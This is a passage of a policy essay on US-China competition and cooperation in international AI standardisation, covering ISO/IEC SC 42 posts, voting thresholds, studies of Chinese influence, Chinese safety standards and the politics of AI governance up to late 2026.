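According to Ding and colleagues, ANSI won SC 42's secretariat after a fierce contest. China gained the opening meeting, a chair from Huawei, and the leadership of a study group on computational approaches to AI, with Liu Yuli of CESI as its first convenor.

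| Post | In 2018 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | ANSI, United States | Still ANSI |
| Chair | Wael William Diab, an American then at Huawei | Still Diab, with a term to the end of 2027 |
| Group on computational approaches | China | Still China in November 2024 |

Countries that arrived early have kept the posts they won, which supports Cihon's advice to engage soon. Canada, Ireland and Japan each had a convenor too, and all three were on CSET's list of best partners, so the allies were well placed, whether or not they had coordinated.

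Holding posts brings a country few votes. The United States and its six recommended partners would have seven votes between them. If all 40 participating countries and no others voted on a late draft, it would need 27 votes to pass, and 11 votes against would block it. The seven allies would therefore need 20 more countries to pass a text, or four more to block one. China, with one vote, would need 26 more to pass a text, or ten more to block one.

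These numbers prevent either side from taking over the committee. They also make a strict safety limit hard to adopt, since any 11 countries with technical objections could block it. A rule that would delay a national champion's next model could easily draw that many objections, while a definition of "neural network" is unlikely to.

Outsiders can see few of SC 42's national votes. In October 2024, though, objections from the United States and Britain, two of the most influential members, did not stop any of six proposed projects from going to a ballot.

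### Whether China has bent the rules

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, found little evidence that China was taking over the international standards bodies, as many people in Washington had come to believe. They read the replies of 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a NIST request for information about China's influence. One described an instance of undue influence, two more asserted that the problem existed, and the other 12 reported no undue influence.

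Fifteen replies are a small sample, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledged that some organisations might have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. But American standards professionals privately told them much the same. They said that Chinese participants usually followed the rules and that the quality of Chinese proposals ranged from very good to weak.

China's participation in ISO grew from 465 committees and subcommittees in 2005 to 668 in 2021, third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. It ran 69 ISO secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. GovAI's *China's Growing Influence over the Rules of the Digital Road*, an essay by Ding, also found that China was submitting more proposals and holding more leadership posts. None of this shows abuse, since a large industrial country that sends more experts will naturally gain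 some influence.

There have been abuses. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had received instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought such cases were more common in bodies whose members are governments, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. The Chinese government also pays companies for each proposal they submit, so some committees receive many poor ones.

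The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Stacking the Deck* gives a more worrying account, arguing that Beijing has become much better at getting its own proposals approved and resisting those it dislikes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a country can become more effective without cheating. For example, Chinese companies get public money and technical help to write strong early drafts, which often have a large effect on the final text. Other governments could fund their own experts in the same way. Sheehan and Feldgoise recommended more support for American participants and warned that excluding China could destroy the international system.

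They considered voluntary adoption the best protection against manipulation, because if a country forces through a bad standard, the rest of the industry can ignore it. But a Chinese or American lab can ignore a good safety standard just as easily, which weakens the case for using standards to restrain a rival.

### China's own safety standards

Chinese standards have more force at home. According to Ding and colleagues, the government often uses them to fill in the details of a law, and officials can audit companies against them even where they are not formally binding. Companies still do much of the drafting, and Zhu's *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (2024) called the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". In December 2024 China set up a new AI standardisation committee with 41 members, including representatives of Baidu and Peking University, according to ORCA, an Indian research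 organisation.

The most relevant text comes from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) calls for companies to evaluate a service before release and monitor it for problems afterwards, and mentions the danger that people could use AI to write malware. A separate 2023 standard on attacks against machine-learning systems calls for companies to test both situations in which attackers see only a system's inputs and outputs and those in which they control its inner workings.

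China's attention to the most extreme risks has been less steady. In 2024 a TC260 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach was to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon compared with an internet search. A chatbot could pass a content filter on hazardous chemicals and still give a skilled chemist dangerous help with planning.

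These details come from the most careful comparison so far, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included Ding, collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. The documents included government policies, company white papers and reports on new models.

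The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk they discussed or the way they proposed to govern AI, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, while "weak" meant that most of it pointed to different views or priorities.

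| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial tests |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing; liability; pilot projects |

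The two countries' documents agree more than the political rivalry might suggest, though mainly about which problems exist. Their weak overlap on risk assessments is surprising, since both countries belong to the committee that built ISO/IEC 42001 around such assessments. Countries with different priorities could probably all accept the standard because it lets each organisation choose its own criteria, though the committee may instead have found common ground that the national documents lacked.

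The study has important limits. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and the sample draws heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump cancelled before the paper appeared. The researchers also did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had labelled the passages. And two governments can write similar sentences without intending to cooperate.

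Siddiqui and colleagues still recommended technical discussions on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, through ISO or a new forum. They wanted these discussions to avoid national security and concentrate on the safety of commercial products. Governments would hold separate talks on weapons-related capabilities and on keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. This division of labour is good for keeping the committees working, but it gives up much of what Cihon had hoped for, because it leaves the most dangerous systems to the talks between governments.

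### When politics arrived

Cihon wrote in April 2019 that AI standards were less political than telecoms standards but would probably become more political. He was right that they would, but they were already political when he wrote. China's 2017 national AI plan had included standards among its goals, and the dispute over SC 42's secretariat came a year before his report. In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan the government's work on AI standards.

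Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* (July 2019), published three months after Cihon's report, described China and the United States as rivals trying to pull the eventual consensus in their own direction. Elham Tabassi of NIST took a calmer view, saying, "One country is not getting exactly what it wants." SC 42 had not yet published a standard of its own on AI safety, so researchers had never had a period free of this rivalry in which to finish one.

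In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ruhlig (2023) described similar worries in Europe about losing influence and about politics splitting technical standards into rival sets. By 2024, the United States, China and the EU had all called standards critical to their AI strategies, according to Kerry's survey for Brookings.

American policy has combined engagement with rivalry throughout. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the first Trump administration wanted NIST to compete with China through the international bodies. The Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese organisations on standards. The exemptions show that trade restrictions can unintentionally hinder engineers' ordinary committee work.

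The second Trump administration has remained interested in standards but has largely avoided talking about safety. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vice President JD Vance said in 2025. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in February 2026, has American leadership as one of its aims. A good standard for agents could make them safer regardless of which country leads, but a government that measures success by leadership has less reason to accept a better proposal from a rival.

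Relations between the United States and China over AI were poor in late 2026. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

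Governments that joined early gained lasting posts, but it is much less clear that safety researchers needed to hurry. Eight years after SC 42's first meeting, James Gealy was editing the testing standard that Singapore had proposed. Evidently, a latecomer with relevant skills and a supportive country could still get an important role. Someone who had joined in 2019 might have known the committee better, but would have spent several years working mainly on terminology and general guidance.

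### Common words and common limits

Politics has not stopped routine work in SC 42. China is leading a proposal with several other countries on the risks of generative AI, and ANSI, the US standards body, still runs the secretariat. The committee's definitions and management standard are open to both sides. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, therefore overstates the split, at least for SC 42, when it describes rival blocs that "no longer share standards".

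The standards bodies are also trying to work more closely together. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report, quotes Paul Gaskell, a British official, on the need to avoid duplicated and conflicting standards. He pointed to a recent global summit on AI standards in London as part of the United Kingdom's work with the ITU, ISO and IEC. Such meetings can keep the three organisations from defining the same term differently. But these organisations already want to cooperate, so bringing them together is easier than persuading two rival governments to restrain their own developers.

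American and Chinese policy statements differ over how much authority UN bodies should have over AI and what values the rules should reflect, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). This disagreement bears on the role of the ITU, which is a UN agency. ISO and IEC are outside the UN, so they may be easier places for the United States to work with China, at least on technical subjects.

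Governments have made their limited progress on dangerous AI outside standards bodies. The United States and China both signed the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul the next year, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments there. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva. Scientists meeting unofficially went further and proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators, but their proposals do not bind governments.

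The presidents agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to the kind of restraint Imbrie and Kania wanted, but there is no sign that it grew out of standards work. The agreement required no shared benchmark or precise definition of AI, because each leader only had to promise that people would make those decisions.

Other limits would need more technical groundwork. To require strict isolation for any model that could carry out serious cyberattacks, the two countries would have to agree on how to measure that ability, what threshold to set, and how to check that laboratories were complying. ISO/IEC 42119-8 could help only with the measurement.
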